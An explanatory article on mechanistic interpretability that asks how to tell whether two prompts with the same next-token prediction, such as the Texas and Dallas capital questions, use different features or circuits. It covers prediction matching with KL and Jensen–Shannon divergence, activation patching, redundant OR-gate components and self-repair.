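# Measuring whether two prompts with the same prediction use different features or circuits in a language model

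## The question and the parts of a language model it concerns

A language model can predict the same next word for two different prompts. For example, "The capital of Texas is" and "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" both lead to "Austin". The first prompt names the state. The second names only a city, so the model must either supply the state itself or link Dallas to Austin directly, without representing Texas. Because the outputs are the same, comparing them can't show whether the model uses the same process on both prompts. That question belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of machine-learning research that explains a network's outputs by the computations inside it.

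In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues studied the second prompt, with "Fact:" in front of it, on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. They traced a two-step route, from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas and "capital" to Austin, and concluded that a shortcut operates beside it. Their method gave them satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose to present successes, so this is good evidence that such a route exists in one model but weak evidence about how common it is. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026), an automated pipeline found an internal signal for the intermediate state or country in 97 of 100 questions of this form, which suggests that such routes are common.

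The first prompt already contains the word "Texas", so the model presumably skips the first step and uses the same second step as it does for the Dallas prompt. The two processes would then be partly the same. But the model could instead store "the capital of Texas is Austin" as a stock phrase, in which case the processing of the two prompts might have little in common until the last layers.

Much of the question's practical interest is in whether an explanation found on some prompts holds for others. Tracing a mechanism is slow, so researchers do it on some prompts and then describe the result as how the model performs the task. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) states the assumption that the same components recall capitals whether the question is about France or Germany. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) tested a similar assumption in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*.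 They wrote variants of a task that changed its syntax, complexity or subject matter, located the part of the model responsible for each variant, and checked whether the part from one variant could reproduce the model's behaviour on another. This worked in both directions for 43 of 136 pairs of variants, in only one direction for 86, and in neither for 7. One task listed objects in boxes and asked what a given box contained. In the open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the part located on questions about the first object scored 0.93 on those questions and 0.27 on questions about the eighth, on a scale where 1 would match the whole model.

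A model can use different circuits to carry out the same process. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five models on a copying task, varying only how common the words in the prompts were. The circuits had different connections but could still perform each other's function.

A model can also produce the same answer by knowing a fact or by guessing it. Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024) point out in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* that a model could complete "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden" just because the name sounds Swedish. They inspected 1,209 prompts that earlier studies had used to find out where GPT-2 XL stores facts, all of which the model completes correctly. They judged that 510 probably relied on heuristics of this kind, and that 365 concerned subjects too obscure for the model to have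 memorised. When they sorted prompts into guesses, heuristics and exact recall, standard interpretability methods gave different results for each group. A model might likewise answer "Austin" to the Dallas question because it memorised the answer, without working out the state. It might then fail on a lesser-known Texas town, which a model that works out the state should presumably handle.

### How a transformer gets from text to a prediction

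The models in these studies are all transformers. A transformer first splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each one, called the token's embedding. In Gemma-3-4B-it, a small open model from Google, this vector has 2,560 numbers. It then passes through a stack of layers, 34 in this model, and each layer computes something from it and adds the result to it. The running vector at each token position is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all previous layers.

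Attention heads and MLP (multi-layer perceptron) blocks do the adding. Attention heads move information between positions. For example, a head can take information from the position of "Dallas" and add it at the position of "is", the last token of the prompt. Each layer has several heads, which run in parallel and add their outputs separately. An MLP block works within one position and transforms the vector there. Earlier work on factual recall attributed much of the lookup to MLP blocks in the middle layers, at the last token of the subject's name, and Saynova and colleagues confirmed this for exact recall. For guesses and heuristics, they found that late MLP blocks at the last token of the prompt mattered more.

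At any one position, the state after the last of L layers is therefore

$$x_L = x_0 + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\Big(\sum_{h} a_{\ell,h} + m_\ell\Big)$$

where $x_0$ is the embedding, $a_{\ell,h}$ is the output of head $h$ in layer $\ell$, and $m_\ell$ is the output of that layer's MLP block. The terms depend on one another, since a head in layer 20 works on whatever the first nineteen layers have left in the stream. And a total does not reveal its terms. Two prompts could reach much the same $x_L$ at their last token through quite different head and MLP outputs.

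The prediction comes from the last position. A final normalisation rescales $x_L$ to a standard size, and the unembedding, a matrix $W_U$ with one row for every token in the vocabulary, converts the result into one score per token. These scores are the logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$z = W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(x_L), \qquad p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

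*MicroLens* (Zahedi, Zhu and Wu, 2026) reports that Gemma's softmax gives "Austin" a probability of 92% for the Dallas question. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so only differences between logits affect them. Researchers often track a single difference, such as the logit of "Austin" minus the logit of "Sacramento". A study has to state how closely two prompts' probabilities must agree to count as the same prediction, because that threshold is a convention.

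### Features and circuits, and how researchers test them

An attention head or MLP block does not necessarily do one recognisable job, and individual neurons inside MLP blocks often respond to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore look for features. A feature is a direction in the space of activations (the vectors inside the model), or a unit in a learned dictionary, that researchers take to represent one variable the model uses. For a direction $v$, the feature's strength at a given position is the dot product of $v$ with the residual stream there. For example, a "Texas" feature should be strong at the token "Dallas".

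A sparse autoencoder is one way to find features. It is a separate, smaller network that researchers train on a model's activations, and it rewrites each activation vector $a$ as

$$a = b + \sum_j z_j d_j + e$$

where the $d_j$ are the dictionary's directions, the $z_j$ are their strengths, $b$ is a constant and $e$ is the error. Training penalises both the error and the total size of the strengths, which pushes most of the $z_j$ to zero. The vector at "Dallas" might then come out as a few active features, one for Texas and another for large cities, plus an error. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, warns that the resulting dictionary is not unique, and that no training of this kind can reliably separate two features that always occur together. Lindsey and colleagues used a relative of the sparse autoencoder with 30 million features, which stands in for the model's MLP blocks.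 They had to carry the errors along as terms they could not interpret.

Rai and colleagues treat the model as a graph, with components as nodes and the direct causal pathways between them as edges. A circuit is a small part of that graph that preserves the model's behaviour on a task when the researcher disables everything outside it. The nodes can also be features. In the Dallas case, the circuit runs from "Dallas" features to "Texas" features, which combine with "say a capital" features to promote "say Austin". Zhao includes intervention in the definition, so a claim about a circuit has to state what happens when someone removes or replaces one of its nodes.

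The result of comparing two prompts can depend on whether we compare components or features. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) traced circuits for individual prompts on a task where the model has to supply the right person's name. One attention head had the same general role on two templates, but the signals it received from each had negative cosine similarity, meaning they pointed in broadly opposite directions. A comparison of components alone would count that head as shared and miss the difference in its signals.

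In ablation, the simpler of the two basic tests, the researcher replaces an activation with zero, its average over many inputs, or its value from another input, and observes how the output changes. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, setting the features for the intermediate state or country to zero lowered the probability of the correct capital, and doubling them raised it. Bayat Makou and colleagues note that the choice of replacement can change which circuit a study recovers for the same model and task.

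Activation patching replaces an activation more selectively, and takes three runs of the model:

1. The clean run uses the original prompt, say the one about Dallas, and the researcher stores the activations.
2. The corrupted run uses a prompt that lacks the relevant information but otherwise matches, such as the same question about Oakland, which leads to "Sacramento".
3. The patched run repeats the corrupted run with one activation copied in from the clean run.

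If the answer moves back towards "Austin", the copied activation held information that matters for it. Zhao expresses the effect as a share of the gap between the first two runs:

$$\rho = \frac{m_{\text{patched}} - m_{\text{corrupted}}}{m_{\text{clean}} - m_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

Here $m$ is a measure of the behaviour, such as the Austin-minus-Sacramento logit difference. If that difference were 4 in the clean run, −4 in the corrupted run and 2 in the patched run, the patch would have recovered 6/8, or 75%, of the behaviour. Even with a high score, the patched activation may not be the only cause. An activation that matters can also get a low score, because a second circuit may produce the same behaviour.

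Zahedi and colleagues ran the swap in the other direction on Gemma, copying single vectors from the Oakland run into the Dallas run. Copying the vector at the city's name changed the answer at any layer up to 24 but had no effect from layer 25 on. Copying the vector at the last token changed the answer only from layer 25 on. So by about layer 25, attention has carried the information needed for the answer from "Dallas" to the last token, "is".

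The same experiments show that finding a feature in the residual stream doesn't establish that the model relies on it. In Gemma, "Texas" can be read at "Dallas" and, in later layers, at the last token too. When Zahedi and colleagues replaced the state represented at the city's name with another state, the model gave the new state's capital in 92% of 40 pairs. The same replacement at the last token worked in at most 8%. The model apparently computes the capital from the first copy of "Texas" and makes little use of the second.

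Results for questions about cities outside the United States are harder to interpret. In 77% of items, the capital became readable at the last token no later than the country did, which suggests a memorised link from city to capital that does not involve the country. But replacing the country at the city's name produced the new country's capital 98% of the time, and this edit should have had no effect if the model used only that direct link. The edit itself may have triggered a computation that the model does not normally use. Zhao warns that adding a feature by hand can bypass the computation that normally produces it.

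### Two questions that resemble this one

Some researchers ask whether two models represent things in similar ways. The universality hypothesis is that similar features and circuits recur from model to model, and Bayat Makou and colleagues cite some support for it, including consistent circuits for a name-completion task across Pythia models of several sizes. As Elhage and colleagues explain, one could rotate a model's entire residual stream, along with the matrices that interact with it, without changing the model's behaviour. Two models therefore share no common set of axes, and a researcher has to match up their features before comparing them. The Austin pair doesn't have this difficulty because both prompts go through the same model with the same weights, so a given head or dictionary unit is the same object on both.

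Other researchers study whether a model represents two meanings of a word differently, such as "flat" in "a flat tyre" and "a flat in London". Zahedi and colleagues suggest that in Gemma the context settles the sense of such a word around layer 16. This question concerns what the vector at one token represents, so a study can answer it without looking at the next-word prediction. The prompts in the Austin pair certainly differ in content, because one contains the token "Texas" and the other contains "Dallas". The question is how much of that difference reaches the steps that produce "Austin".

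## When two predictions count as matched

A prediction-matched pair is two prompts whose next-token predictions agree under a stated criterion and tolerance. Without matching, a difference in features may only reflect a difference in the answer. For example, if a researcher compared "The capital of Texas is" with "The capital of California is" and found different features active near the end of the model, some of those features would simply promote "Austin" on one prompt and "Sacramento" on the other. The comparison couldn't show whether the model had also looked up the two capitals in different ways. If both prompts instead lead to "Austin" with the same probability, an internal difference between them can't just reflect a different answer, or more confidence in the same answer.

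### Criteria from weak to strong

The weakest criterion is that both prompts have the same most likely next token. Suppose the model gives "Austin" a probability of 0.9 on the Texas prompt and 0.6 on the Dallas prompt. The pair meets this criterion despite the large difference in probability.

A stricter test is whether the logit difference between two chosen answers is the same. This difference equals the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. Here it is ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20 for the Texas prompt and ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41 for the Dallas prompt, so the two don't match. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) uses this measure on a task where the model chooses between two names. But the measure ignores all other tokens. If one prompt gives "Austin" 0.90 and "Houston" 0.09, and another gives "Austin" 0.30, "Houston" 0.03 and "a" 0.60, both have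 a logit difference of 2.30 even though their top tokens differ.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence takes in the whole vocabulary. For distributions P and Q it is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_i p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

In the two-outcome example this gives 0.9 ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.4) = 0.226 nats, the nat being the unit that goes with natural logarithms. Swapping the two prompts gives 0.311, so a study has to state the direction. The Jensen–Shannon divergence avoids this by comparing each distribution with their average, M:

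$$D_{\mathrm{JS}}(P,Q) = \tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,M) + \tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,M)$$

Here M gives "Austin" 0.75, and the result is 0.063 nats. The maximum is ln 2, or about 0.693.

Pinsker's inequality implies that no token's probability can differ between the two prompts by more than √(KL/2), so a KL tolerance of 0.001 nats allows a difference of at most 2.2 percentage points. The top token can still differ within that tolerance. If "Austin" and "Houston" have probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49 on one prompt and 0.49 and 0.51 on the other, the KL divergence is only 0.0008 nats. It therefore makes sense to require the same top token as well as a small divergence.

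The strictest criterion compares whole continuations. Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023), in *Prompts have evil twins*, defined the distance between two prompts as the KL divergence between the texts a model would write after each. To estimate it, they sampled n texts $d_i$ from the model after prompt $p^*$ and averaged the difference in log probability:

$$\hat d(p^*\,\|\,p) = \frac1n \sum_{i=1}^{n} \big[\ln P(d_i \mid p^*) - \ln P(d_i \mid p)\big]$$

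A text's log probability is a sum over its tokens, so this figure tends to grow with length and isn't comparable with a single-token figure like 0.226. When GPT-4 tried to guess the prompt "Describe the star formation process." from the prompt's outputs, its guess ("What leads to the creation of new stars?") scored 16.3, while a garbled string from an automated search scored 4.4. A sensible question on the same topic can therefore be further from the original prompt in behaviour than a nearly meaningless string is.

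The Austin question concerns one token, so a study of it doesn't need to match whole continuations. If it matches only that token, its results don't support any claims about the text that follows "Austin".

### What an exact match implies

Write $h_A$ and $h_B$ for the residual stream after the last layer, at the last token of each prompt. Let $n$ be the final normalisation and $W$ the unembedding matrix. An exact match over the vocabulary means

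$$\mathrm{softmax}(W\,n(h_A)) = \mathrm{softmax}(W\,n(h_B))$$

The log probability of a token is its logit minus a term that is the same for every token. Equal probabilities therefore imply that the two sets of logits differ only by a constant $c$:

$$W\big(n(h_A) - n(h_B)\big) = c\,\mathbf{1}$$

Now subtract the average row of $W$ from each of its rows, and write $\tilde W$ for the result. This centring removes the constant:

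$$\tilde W\big(n(h_A) - n(h_B)\big) = 0$$

If $\tilde W$ has full column rank, it sends only the zero vector to zero, so $n(h_A) = n(h_B)$. Full column rank is plausible because $W$ has far more rows than columns. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) lists 152,064 tokens and vectors of 3,584 numbers for the open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Researchers should still check the rank for the model they are studying.

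An exact match therefore determines the last state except for whatever the normalisation discards. Root-mean-square normalisation discards the vector's length, so $h_B$ could be a rescaled copy of $h_A$. Layer normalisation also discards any constant added to all the coordinates. (Both statements ignore a tiny stabilising term and assume that no learned scale factor is zero.) The two prompts can still differ in earlier layers, at earlier positions, and in the separate head and MLP outputs that sum to the last state. Comparing the normalised last states of an exactly matched pair is pointless because they must be equal.

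In practice, two different prompts will almost never match exactly. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini et al., 2025) proves that different prompts almost surely produce different last-token states, assuming smooth activation functions, randomly initialised weights and a finite number of gradient-descent steps. Two prompts could still match exactly if their states differed only in what the normalisation discards, but this is very unlikely.

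Two prompts with the same top token can still have very different last-layer states. Nikolaou and colleagues put 10,000 different Wikipedia passages in front of "Complete this: The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy", where the next token is "dog". In Llama-3.1-8B, the two closest last-layer states were 6.2 apart. Two code snippets that differed only in trailing line breaks, one of the closest pairs they found for that model, were 1.3 apart.

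### How much room a near match leaves

For small changes in the logits, the KL divergence is approximately half their variance, weighted by the probabilities:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} \approx \tfrac12 \sum_i p_i\,(\Delta z_i - \overline{\Delta z})^2, \qquad \overline{\Delta z} = \sum_i p_i\,\Delta z_i$$

*Steering Without Breaking* (2026) derives the equivalent matrix form. Because each change is weighted by $p_i$, large changes to the logits of unlikely tokens have little effect. This makes confident predictions easy to match. If the model gives "Austin" a probability of 0.999 on both prompts but puts the remaining 0.001 on entirely different tokens, the Jensen–Shannon divergence is only 0.0007 nats.

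The unembedding leaves further room. Let $\delta = n(h_A) - n(h_B)$, and let $\sigma_k$ and $v_k$ be the singular values of $\tilde W$ and the directions that go with them. Then

$$\|\tilde W\delta\|^2 = \sum_k \sigma_k^2\,(v_k\cdot\delta)^2$$

A singular value measures how strongly $\tilde W$ stretches vectors along its direction. If two states differ by a length of 5 along a direction with a singular value of 0.01, the centred logits differ by a total length of only 0.05, and the KL divergence stays below 0.001 nats. Along a direction with a singular value of 10, the same difference would change the centred logits by 50. So if $\tilde W$ has full rank, two states that give exactly the same prediction must be equal, but two states that give very nearly the same prediction can still be far apart. Only the unembedding reads the state after the last layer, so such a difference may have no effect.

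Differences at earlier layers can affect later tokens even when they don't affect the next one. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) studies this with sequences from hidden Markov models, which are random processes that move between unobserved states and emit a token from each. The next-token prediction comes from multiplying a belief, which is a probability for each hidden state, by a matrix of emission probabilities. For some of these processes, the belief can change in a direction that the matrix sends to zero. The next-token prediction then stays the same, but predictions further ahead can change because the hidden states may lead to different futures. The Mess3 process has no such direction because its matrix has full rank.

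### What matching leaves uncontrolled

The two prompts still differ in other ways even when their predictions of "Austin" match perfectly. The Texas prompt has five words and the Dallas prompt has eight, so the final "is" sits at a different position. The Dallas prompt also contains "state" and "containing", which activate their own features whether or not the model computes "Texas" as an intermediate step. Other pairs may differ in topic or format.

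Wording alone can change which parts of a model a study identifies. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) traced circuits for prompts that ask a model to rate something, then traced them again after rewording the prompts. Shared nodes made up more than 45% of the combined set in every comparison, which could still leave around half of the nodes unshared after nothing but a rewording. (The paper did not match the predictions, so some of the change may come from different ratings.)

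For the Austin pair, a better comparison would use "The capital of the state called Texas is". It has eight words, like the Dallas prompt, and differs from it only in saying "called Texas" instead of "containing Dallas". If the features or circuits used for the Dallas prompt differ from those used for this version about as much as from those used for the five-word one, then length and most of the wording don't explain the difference.

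### Building the pairs and choosing a tolerance

One way to build pairs is to write prompts from templates, run them through the model and keep those that match. This gives natural text, but many candidates may fail to match. Another method is to vary something that shouldn't affect the answer. Besides adding random prefixes, Nikolaou and colleagues wrote translation and addition prompts that differed only in the separator, such as "House ->" and "House :" after two worked examples. These pairs easily match on the answer, but nobody would expect a colon to change the mechanism the model uses to translate "house", so they are more useful for measuring the noise floor, which is the difference measured when nothing of interest differs.

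Researchers can also search for matches automatically, but the search tends to produce garbled text. Melamed and colleagues, who used this method, found that replacing random tokens harmed their optimised prompts more than natural ones. In *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models* (2025), simple classifiers could tell optimised prompts from natural ones by the activations at the last token, although the outputs were similar. These pairs show that similar predictions can come from very different internal states, but they are much weaker evidence about whether two ordinary questions use different features or circuits.

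Near matches may be common, at least in small settings. *Why is prompting hard?* (2025) scored every prompt up to a fixed length for models that predict binary sequences, and found many prompts around the best one whose KL divergences were similar and close to zero.

The tolerance has no natural value. Nikolaou and colleagues counted two internal states as a collision only if every coordinate agreed to within roughly one part in 100,000, and none of their pairs met that threshold. A tolerance for matched predictions has to be much looser. One reasonable choice is the divergence between the predictions for trivial rewordings of the same question, such as "The capital of Texas is" and "Texas's capital is". Researchers should set the tolerance before they look at any activations, since otherwise they could adjust it until they got the internal difference they hoped for.

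They should also apply it to each pair, because opposite differences can cancel in an average, for instance if the Dallas-type prompt is more confident in half of the pairs and less confident in the rest. A non-significant average difference isn't evidence of a match either, since a small or noisy sample can produce one even when the predictions differ. Ferrara instead uses an equivalence test, which supports a match only if it rejects both the hypothesis that the difference is at least $+\delta$ and the hypothesis that it is at most $-\delta$. For a mean KL divergence, which can't be negative, only the upper limit matters.

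### Pairs that fail to match

Discarding the pairs that don't match can bias the result. Suppose a researcher tries 100 Texas towns in place of Dallas. The model has memorised a direct link to Austin for 40 of them and has to work out the state for the other 60. If 90% of the memorised towns and 30% of the rest give predictions within the tolerance, the researcher keeps 36 memorised towns and 18 others. Memorised towns were 40% of the original sample but are 67% of the matched one. The study would overstate how often the model skips the intermediate step, even if it correctly identified how the model handled each town.

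The filter can also make a shortcut and a two-step route appear to substitute for each other even if they were unrelated in the full sample. If either one can make the model confident when it is strong, then among confident answers a weak shortcut will tend to occur with a strong two-step route. At a minimum, a study should report how many pairs it dropped, how they differed from the pairs it kept, and whether the result holds at other tolerances.

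Statistical adjustment keeps all the pairs. The researcher might fit

$$D_{\text{internal}} = \alpha + \beta\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}} + \gamma\,\Delta_{\text{length}} + \text{error}$$

and read $\alpha$ as the expected internal difference between prompts of equal length with identical predictions. The square root is there because, for small changes, halving the logit changes cuts the KL divergence to a quarter. This uses more of the data and can account for length as well. But it relies on the assumed shape of the relationship, and if few pairs have a divergence near zero, $\alpha$ is an extrapolation.

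Adjusting for output divergence doesn't remove the selection problem either, because the mechanisms under study produce that divergence. Ferrara avoids conditioning on observed divergence for a similar reason, and instead models the response to an intervention strength that the experimenter sets in advance. Prompts have no comparable strength to set, so the nearest equivalent is probably to choose towns by something that doesn't depend on the model's answer, such as how often they appear in ordinary text, and report the results for all of them.

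### Matching interventions by their effect on the output

Researchers face a similar problem when they change activations directly. A large effect might come from the specific feature they changed, or any change of the same length might have produced it. They usually control for this with a random change of equal length. Ferrara argues that this control is too weak because a random direction mostly misses the directions the model uses, so it disrupts the model less at the same length.

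Ferrara's study tested whether models can report changes to their own activations. It aimed to compare the real change with a random one that moved the prediction equally far from the model's normal prediction, measured by Jensen–Shannon divergence. The match was close for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with a mean divergence of 0.231 for the random change and 0.234 for the real one. For Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, the random change moved the prediction further than the real one, at 0.080 against 0.057. The other six models had only the fixed-length control, so one model out of eight had a properly matched comparison.

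Saha, Joshi and colleagues (2026) describe two controls of this kind for Neural FOXP2, a method that edits features to make Hindi or Spanish a model's default language. One control changes how the model samples its output until the average entropy (the spread of the probabilities) shifts as much as it does under the real edit. The other adds noise to the activations until the average KL divergence over the first few tokens matches the edit's. If either control also made Hindi the default, the edit's effect could come from a general disturbance of the output. The test is well designed, but the preprint's list of default settings contains the drafting note "replace with your actual values where applicable", so the preprint's numbers may be unreliable.

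*How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) matches each control to the real intervention by KL divergence on unrelated prompts, which succeeded for 94.7% of the attempted controls. The real interventions shifted the target behaviour by 0.124 on average, while the shifts from the controls stayed near zero. Each comparison used only 20 random directions, so the paper treats its cut-offs as descriptive.

All of these methods match how far the output moves from a baseline, but they don't match the resulting predictions to each other. One change could raise "Houston" and another could raise "Sacramento" by the same amount, and both outputs could be equally far from the original prediction. In a prediction-matched pair, the two prompts' predictions have to agree with each other, which is a stronger condition.

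### Most comparisons match the task instead

Most published comparisons match the task or the accuracy but let the prediction vary. *Judge Circuits* keeps the rating task the same and changes the wording. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* compares templates that order the names differently in one name-completion task. *The System Prompt Illusion* (2026) keeps the user's message the same and varies the system prompt, the instructions that come before it. In each case, differences inside the model may partly reflect differences in its prediction.

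A difference in predictions weakens evidence that two prompts use different mechanisms more than evidence that they use the same ones. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) looks for mechanisms common to several styles of prompt, and reports attention heads whose output translates into words like "cities" on the prompt "The capital city of Japan is". If the same heads did this for Texas, they would still count as shared even though the answers differ. Matching the predictions instead weakens evidence of shared mechanisms. Both prompts in the Austin pair must end by promoting "Austin", so they will probably share some features near the output even if the model reached the answer by unrelated routes.

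Equal accuracy is an even weaker match. Two templates could each get 80 out of 100 questions right but both be right on only 60. The predicted distribution can also change substantially without a reliable change in accuracy. In *SemanticFold*, Liu and Huang (2026) merged neighbouring internal states in Qwen3-1.7B and measured how far its predictions moved from those of the unmodified model. Exempting the last positions from merging cut the mean KL divergence from 1.404 to 0.527. Accuracy rose by an estimated 1.56 percentage points, but the 95% interval, from −3.11 to 6.22, includes zero.

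Researchers who already have task-matched prompts can address much of this with little extra compute. The same run of the model produces both the activations and the output probabilities, so researchers can report the divergence between the output distributions for every pair of prompts and check whether the internal differences shrink as the predictions get closer.

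## What it means for the machinery to differ

Every attention head and MLP block computes something on every prompt, so no part of the model ever drops out completely. What can differ is what each part computes and how much the answer depends on it. When researchers say that two prompts use different mechanisms, they may mean any of four things:

- The same features have different values. For example, a "Texas" feature might have a strength of 9 on the Texas prompt and 5 on the Dallas prompt.
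- The same components carry different features. An attention head might copy "Texas" to the last token on one prompt and "Dallas" on the other.
- The answer depends on different components or connections. An MLP block that derives "Texas" from "Dallas" might be essential for the Dallas prompt and irrelevant to the Texas prompt.
- The model follows a different algorithm, meaning a different series of steps. It might look up the capital of a named state on one prompt and recall a memorised link between a city and a capital on the other.

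A pair of prompts can be the same in one of these senses and different in another. Suppose one prompt asks for the capital of Texas and the other for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model works out "Texas" from "Dallas", then uses the same heads and MLP blocks for both prompts. Comparing only this last step will show the same components, but comparing the whole circuits will show that the Dallas prompt needs extra ones. Whether the algorithm is the same depends on how we describe it. "Find the state, then look up its capital" fits both prompts if reading the word "Texas" counts as finding the state, while "look up one fact" fits only the Texas prompt.

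Most of these differences are also differences of degree. Suppose two heads together add 4 to the logit difference between "Austin" and "Sacramento" on both prompts. If the heads add 3 and 1 on the Texas prompt and 1 and 3 on the Dallas prompt, both prompts use the same two heads in different proportions. If they add 4 and 0 on one prompt and 0 and 4 on the other, most people would call that a different mechanism. The cases in between form a continuous range, so someone has to choose where to draw the line. Even a difference in algorithm could be one of degree. Lindsey and colleagues found a shortcut operating beside the two-step route through "Texas", so two prompts could use the same two routes in different proportions.

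### Some hard cases

The same component can respond to different features on two prompts, as the name-completion head did when its incoming signals pointed in broadly opposite directions on two templates. If the head adds the same vector to the residual stream on both prompts, the prompts differ only in what triggers it, and its effect on later layers is the same. If it adds different vectors, later steps may differ too. These differences are a matter of degree, because two directions can be more or less similar, but they can be large.

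If the Texas and Dallas prompts share only their last step, the proportion of the circuit they share is again a matter of degree. But the extra first step creates what looks more like a difference of kind, because the model could get the Dallas question wrong by placing Dallas in the wrong state, a mistake it can't make when the prompt names the state.

A model can also apply the same algorithm to different content. "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" and "The capital of the state containing Houston is" both lead to "Austin", and the model may go through "Texas" each time. The city features differ, and different neurons may store each city's location, but most researchers would say that the model completes both prompts in the same way. A study of the Austin pair could use the Houston prompt to estimate how much internal difference a change of content alone produces.

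Deciding whether the machinery differs requires some idea of what makes two algorithms the same. Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008) argue in *When are two algorithms the same?* that no precise definition captures the ordinary idea. Their main example is Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers. One version repeatedly divides and keeps the remainder, and the other repeatedly subtracts the smaller number from the larger. People can reasonably disagree about whether these are the same algorithm. On a simple machine that writes numbers as tally marks, the natural way to divide is by repeated subtraction, so the difference disappears. Blass and colleagues also describe very different algorithms connected by a chain of small changes, none of which clearly turns one algorithm into the other. This suggests that any claim that two algorithms are the same needs a stated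 level of detail, and that borderline cases will be partly a matter of judgement.

### Redundant components

Suppose two heads can each bring "Texas" to the last token, and either alone is enough to produce "Austin". Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, call this arrangement an OR gate. In an AND gate, a later component needs all of its inputs. In an ADDER gate, each input contributes a share of the effect.

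Most circuit searches start from the normal run and corrupt one connection at a time, which Chen and colleagues call noising. If the search corrupts the first head in an OR gate, the second still delivers "Texas" and the answer doesn't change, so the search discards the first head and then has to keep the second. If it had tested them in the opposite order, it would have kept the first. The smallest circuit that reproduces the model's output needs only one connection from each OR gate, and it doesn't matter which. A model with ten two-way OR gates would have 2¹⁰, or 1,024, equally small circuits for the same behaviour. Two picked at random would agree on five of the ten gates on average.

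A researcher could easily mistake this for a difference between prompts. The search might return the first head for the Texas prompt and the second for the Dallas prompt, even though both heads do the same work on both prompts. One remedy is denoising, which starts from the corrupted run and restores one connection at a time. Restoring either head brings back "Austin", so denoising finds both. But denoising misses AND gates, because restoring one input isn't enough. Chen and colleagues therefore run both noising and denoising. They classify connections that only noising finds as AND, those that only denoising finds as OR, and those that both find as ADDER. Unless the two searches use comparable thresholds, some ADDER connections end up in the wrong group. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, OR gates typically joined backup paths for the same function.

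Some backups become active only when another component fails. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured how much of an attention head's contribution the rest of the model makes up for when researchers replace the head's output. For example, if a head adds 2 to a token's logit but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.5, other components have made up 1.5. In the open model Pythia-1B, many heads in later layers showed this effect on text from the model's training data. The effect also appeared in other model sizes and families, but the repair was imperfect.

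If machinery means whatever causally produces a prediction on a given prompt, a backup head that contributes nothing on the normal run isn't part of it. Two heads that both supply "Texas" on the normal run are both part of it, even if the model would still predict "Texas" with either one ablated. Ablating one head at a time can't distinguish these cases, because the prediction stays the same in both. Researchers also need to measure what each head contributes before they ablate anything.

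A model can compensate for ablated heads in different ways. In GPT-2 Small, certain heads copy the correct name in the name-completion task. *Copy Suppression* (2023) reports that when researchers ablate these heads, backup heads attend to the name more and copy it themselves. "Negative" heads, which normally push the name's logit down, attend to it less and so push it down less. Two negative heads account for 39% of this self-repair. Both changes help the output recover. They are different kinds of mechanism, though the model can combine them in any proportion.

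### Two ways to produce the same repetition

The clearest positive case comes from *Repetitions are not all alike* (Mahaut and Franzon, 2025). Language models often fall into loops, repeating the same words indefinitely, particularly under greedy decoding, where the model always outputs its most likely token. Mahaut and Franzon cut 16,000 human-written sentences to their first 50 characters and had Pythia-1.4B continue each one for up to 300 tokens. The model fell into a loop in 82% of cases. They kept the prompts that led to loops as the "natural" condition, and where the loop started late, they extended the prompt to the start of the loop.

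For the other condition, they wrote the text of each loop twice as a new prompt. The model continued the loop every time. They called this the in-context learning (ICL) condition, because the model can pick up the pattern from the prompt. Each natural prompt therefore has an ICL partner that produces the same repeated words.

To see which attention heads were responsible, they trained a map from each head's output to scores over the vocabulary. They then measured how strongly the head favoured the token that continues the loop over the most likely token that would break it. A positive score means that the head supports the loop. (The printed formula applies a softmax to this difference, which couldn't produce the negative scores they report, so the exact scale is unclear.) Four heads stood out:

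| Head | Natural prompts | ICL prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 4, head 4 | Fades after the second repetition | Stays active, reaching 0.15 |
| Layer 9, head 9 | Falls slowly after the second repetition, still near 0.15 by about the eighth | Falls faster, to below 0 by about the eighth |
| Layer 8, head 12 | Settles around 0.15 | Negative |
| Layer 10, head 2 | Never above 0.05 | Reaches about 0.15 |

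The first two heads differ in their values, since they work in both conditions but follow different courses, while the other two are a difference in components because each supports the loop in only one condition. Among the remaining heads, support for the loop on natural prompts was spread over many, and none opposed it significantly. On ICL prompts, most scored just above zero and a few opposed the loop, with scores as low as −0.18.

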